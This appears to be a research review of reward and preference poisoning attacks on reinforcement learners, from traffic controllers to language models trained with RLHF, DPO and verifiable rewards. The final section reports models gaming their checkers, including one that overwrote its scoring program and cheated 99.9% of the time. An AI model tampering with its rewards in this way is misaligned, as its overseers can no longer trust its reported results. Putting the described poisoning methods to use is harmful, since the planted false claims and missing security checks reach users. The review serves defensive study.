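There is little evidence on poisoned pretraining. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) found that a transformer could learn new Frozen Lake grids even after training on the trajectories of random agents, but the rewards in those trajectories were genuine. Sasnauskas and colleagues cite two earlier papers, which found that in-context learners are sensitive to disturbances in their pretraining data.

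In the federated studies by Maity and Mitra and by Fang and colleagues, some agents are corrupt during training. The honest agents all face the same or nearly the same task, so adding more of them doesn't make the training tasks more varied.

Training a language model on thousands of separate problems is closer to the situation Bouhaddi and Adi have in mind, if each problem counts as a very short environment. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the correct answers to some of 2,048 training problems with the model's own most common wrong answer, so the model was rewarded for repeating its mistakes. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the training answers were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but generalised less well.

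So few correctly labelled problems are unlikely to have outweighed the mislabelled ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points to another explanation. Training on entirely wrong answers did no better than rewarding the model just for using the right format, so any gain may reflect better use of skills the model already had. Noisy data also reduced accuracy by 8–10% compared with clean data.

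Neither paper varies how much the training problems differ from one another. To test Bouhaddi and Adi's proposal, researchers would have to poison a fixed number of training environments, then vary the number of unpoisoned ones and how much they differ. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

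## Has reward poisoning been shown in applied systems and language models?

Researchers have demonstrated reward poisoning in simulations of practical systems, on a real chip in a laboratory, and in the training of language models. None of the attacks described below was carried out on a system in use. Some falsify something other than the reward, and others poison a fixed dataset, so the theory of online poisoning covers these attacks only in part.

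### A simulated radio network

Tashman and Cherkaoui simulate a radio network in which unlicensed users share a frequency band with licensed ones. A panel of small reflecting elements on a building steers the signal towards the receivers. A SAC agent controls the transmitter and the panel, and its reward is essentially the unlicensed users' total data rate.

The attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and could alter the reward through a hijacked feedback link or a misbehaving device. It acts only when the agent's recent rewards exceed a threshold, either reversing the sign of the reward or multiplying it by a factor below 1. Lower thresholds triggered the attack more often and did more damage. At a threshold of 1.8, shrinking the rewards held the agent back more than reversing them did.

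The defence first clips every reward to the range from −2 to 2. It then keeps a reward only if it lies within two standard deviations of the average of recently accepted rewards, and otherwise discards the whole step. The first ten rewards, which Tashman and Cherkaoui assume are genuine, set the initial average. In their test against sign reversal, averaged over ten runs, the undefended agent settled on a worse policy, while the defended one kept a higher and steadier data rate. They show this recovery only as learning curves and do not report how much of the lost data rate the defence restored.

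They did not test the defence against shrunken rewards, which are harder to filter. Suppose genuine rewards average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the filter accepts anything from 1.1 to 1.9. The filter would reject a reward of 1.5 that was reversed to −1.5, but accept one that was multiplied by 0.8 to give 1.2. Accepting shrunken rewards also lowers the running average, so the attacker can shrink later ones further. Clipping rewards to between −2 and 2 stops neither attack, because both false values are already in that range.

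Tashman and Cherkaoui say that Bouhaddi and Adi's proposal needs a lot of computation and that their own needs very little, but they don't test the two side by side. Their filter compares rewards with the learner's own past, so it doesn't need other environments, but the rewards must be unpoisoned when training starts.

### Traffic signals and a real chip

Traffic signals are another possible target, because a controller may depend on reports that vehicles send by radio. *Promoting or Hindering* (2024) presents a black-box attack on learned signal controllers. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) list this attack as one on the reward in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*.

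Their own attack falsifies what the controller observes. They simulated a real junction in Cologne, where a PPO agent chooses the green phase from the queue lengths and waiting times in eight lanes. The attacker sees one approach road and can only add fake vehicles to the queues reported there. Ten fake vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.3 seconds to 15.4, and twenty raised it to 27.2. This attacker had trained a rough imitation of the controller, but an attacker who always reported the largest permitted queue did at least as much damage (average waits of 17.5 and 28.4 seconds). With ten fake vehicles per lane, waits on the attacker's own road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while those on the other roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021) had earlier studied groups of cars that send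 false data to shorten their own trips.

In both studies the controller had finished learning, and Saleh and colleagues calculated its reward from the true traffic. If a controller kept learning from the same reports, the fake vehicles would also affect its reward, by an amount that depends on the reward's design. Saleh and colleagues' reward is the reduction in queues and waiting times since the last decision, so a constant number of fake vehicles cancels out. Adding fake vehicles would cause a false penalty, and removing them would cause an equal bonus. With at most 20 fake vehicles over two lanes, and queues divided by 40, the total false reward from queue lengths could never exceed 0.5 in either direction. If the reward were simply minus the queue length, the same 20 vehicles would lower the reward by 0.5 at every decision.

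*Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (Slooff, Etim and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to a real system. The researchers corrupted the rewards of an online Q-learner running on a real microcontroller, although its task was a simulated four-by-four grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Briefly disturbing the chip's power supply while it read a reward could change the value, most often to about 2.12, and sometimes to an enormous negative number or NaN ("not a number"). The attack requires physical access and precise timing. In the experiment, the chip's own software signalled the right moment, which an unmodified device would not do.

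How long the damage lasts depends on the false reward. The learning rate was 0.7, so a reward of 2.12 in place of 0 raises a table entry by about 1.5, more than the goal is worth. Each later update with the true reward removes 70% of the error, which leaves about 0.04 after three updates if the value of the next state is correct. A false reward of NaN does permanent damage, because any average that includes NaN is also NaN.

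Slooff and colleagues also evaluated a defence that keeps three copies of the Q-table and takes a majority vote, which corrects a fault in one copy. But the chip reads each reward once and uses it to update all three copies, so a false reward with an ordinary value corrupts all three and the vote cannot correct it. Training in several environments that share one reward channel has the same weakness.

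Their largest effect came from a fault in the Q-table. They disturbed the updates of a traffic-light controller, using a real chip and simulated traffic, until one entry became infinite. Because each update uses the best value in the next state, the infinity spread to about 20 of the table's 512 entries. The accumulated waiting time rose from about 133 seconds to about 19,500, and the controller did not recover within 100 episodes. Under the same update rule, an infinite reward should do similar damage, though checking that every reward is finite would prevent it.

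### Flipped preferences

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns scores that explain their choices. The usual formula for the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. If 80 of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(80/20)=1.39$ in A's favour. If an attacker flips 35 of those 80 labels, A has 45 votes left and the gap becomes $\ln(45/55)=-0.20$. The language model then earns more for B, although the attacker never touched a reward directly.

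RankPoison, an attack from 2023, flips selected rankings in this way. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) group it with attacks that mainly changed a model's style or planted a hidden trigger. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) measured how poisoned preference data affected a reward model and then a language model trained over several rounds on the answers that the reward model scored highest. The more strongly the data had poisoned the reward model, the more the language model changed. Making the language model speak well of a chosen subject was easier than making it speak badly. For five subjects, at most 3% of replies had the intended negative tone even after three rounds.

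Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* works out what flipped labels do to a simplified DPO model, whose preferences are linear in a set of features. Flipping the label of comparison $i$ shifts the training gradient by

$$v_i=o_i\,\beta\,\big(\psi(s_i,a_i)-\psi(s_i,a_i')\big).$$

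Here $\psi$ gives the features of each answer to prompt $s_i$, $o_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on which answer won, and $\beta$ is a constant of the training method. The shift doesn't depend on the model's current state, so an attacker can calculate it before training starts. The attacker then needs a set of flips that cancels $g^\dagger$, the gradient with which the clean data would push the model away from the target policy. Each flip contributes at most $2\beta$, so

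$$\text{number of flips}\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and a gradient of length 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. The attacker can only flip comparisons already in the data, so a suitable set of flips may not exist.

The gradient is a sum over comparisons, so doubling the dataset with similar comparisons roughly doubles the minimum number of flips. An attack on an online no-regret learner can require less tampering in the long run. Once false rewards have made the learner avoid an action, it rarely collects the evidence that would correct them, whereas a fixed dataset contains all the contrary evidence from the start.

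In a test on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, researchers built a target policy from seven known flips, so a solution was certain to exist. The attack algorithms found all seven flips. The policy retrained on the flipped data was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target.

### Votes from ordinary users

Hillel and colleagues study an attacker who has no access to the training data and can only write prompts and upvote or downvote answers. The attacker asks the model to toss a coin to decide whether to give a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false one. The researchers simulated the resulting logs, mixed them with ordinary feedback and trained an open seven-billion-parameter model. In the main tests, they poisoned 200 of the 2,000 examples.

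On questions with two options, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%. For fake financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. When asked to write code, the model left out a security check in 60% of its solutions. Invented facts rarely appeared in free-form answers, however, turning up only 16% of the time even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned.

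These tests used KTO, a method that learns from single up or down votes. Hillel and colleagues call the effect under DPO comparable, but the rates they report for DPO are much lower, at 11% for two-option questions and 5% for free answers.

They also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the fake news 73% of the time. This is compatible with a bound that grows with the dataset, because only comparisons that work against the target policy raise that bound. Feedback on recipes or homework has little bearing on a stock-market headline, so adding more of it does little to counter the poisoning. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

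The experiments used a fixed training dataset, whereas companies may retrain their models repeatedly on new feedback. A model that had picked up a false claim would then repeat it to more users, some of whom might vote it down, but the attacker could also vote again. The experiments don't show whether the users' downvotes would outweigh the attacker's votes.

Hillel and colleagues mention one real event, OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. They cite it to illustrate a risk of learning from user feedback, not as an attack. If users sincerely reward flattery, the problem is closer to reward hacking than to reward poisoning.

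### Errors in automatic rewards

Training with verifiable rewards replaces human votes with an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a stored one or running tests on a program. The problems usually come from a fixed list, but the model is an online learner because it learns from answers it has just generated. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of mistakes in these rewards. Most of the studies concern faulty checkers with no attacker involved, but they show how corrupted rewards affect this kind of learner.

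Suppose the checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one $\rho^+$, so the advantage of being right shrinks from 1 to

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^- .$$

If $J$ is positive, the model should still learn, but more slowly. If it is negative, wrong answers earn more reward than correct ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this by randomly flipping the results of programming tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the model learned nothing at $J=0$ and collapsed when $J$ was negative.

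Their review includes these results, given as the percentage of problems solved:

| Error in the checker | Model or task | Without the error | With the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the rewards on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| Random errors with $J=0.3$, mostly rejecting correct answers | Qwen2.5-3B, programming | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Random errors with $J=0.3$, mostly accepting wrong answers | Qwen2.5-3B, programming | 20.8 | 14.6 |
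| Rewards wrong answers that contain "python" | Arithmetic tasks | 85.6 | 0.6 |
| Rewards wrong answers that open with "Certainly" | Arithmetic tasks | 85.6 | 64.3 |

Models differ in how well they tolerate random errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4. According to *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, some earlier claims of robustness were based on "noisy" datasets that still contained correct answers.

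If the error rates are known, the trainer can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) used a checker that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones. The news app's faulty log in the earlier example had the same error rates, and one of the paper's two corrections is the one used there. Both corrections brought the average score over six mathematics benchmarks close to the result with clean rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive* points out that such corrections assume independent errors and accurate estimates of their rates. They therefore fail here too against an attacker who chooses which rewards to falsify.

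The last two rows of the table are the closest to targeted poisoning, since the researchers deliberately made the checker reward a particular word. The damage depended on how much extra reward the word brought and how often the model already used it, so an attacker would do best to choose something the model already writes occasionally. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Raising the reward for a target action takes a lot of effort if the attacker has to falsify each reward separately, but an attacker who can alter the checker's code only has to do so once, and later false rewards take no further effort.

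*Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) extends hidden-trigger attacks to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Models can also find a checker's flaws without an attacker's help. Gupta and Joshi describe one example in which another language model judged the answers, and 94% of the outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:". In another example, a clear case of reward tampering, the model could overwrite the program that scored it. It eventually cheated 99.9% of the time and solved only 1.2% of the problems.
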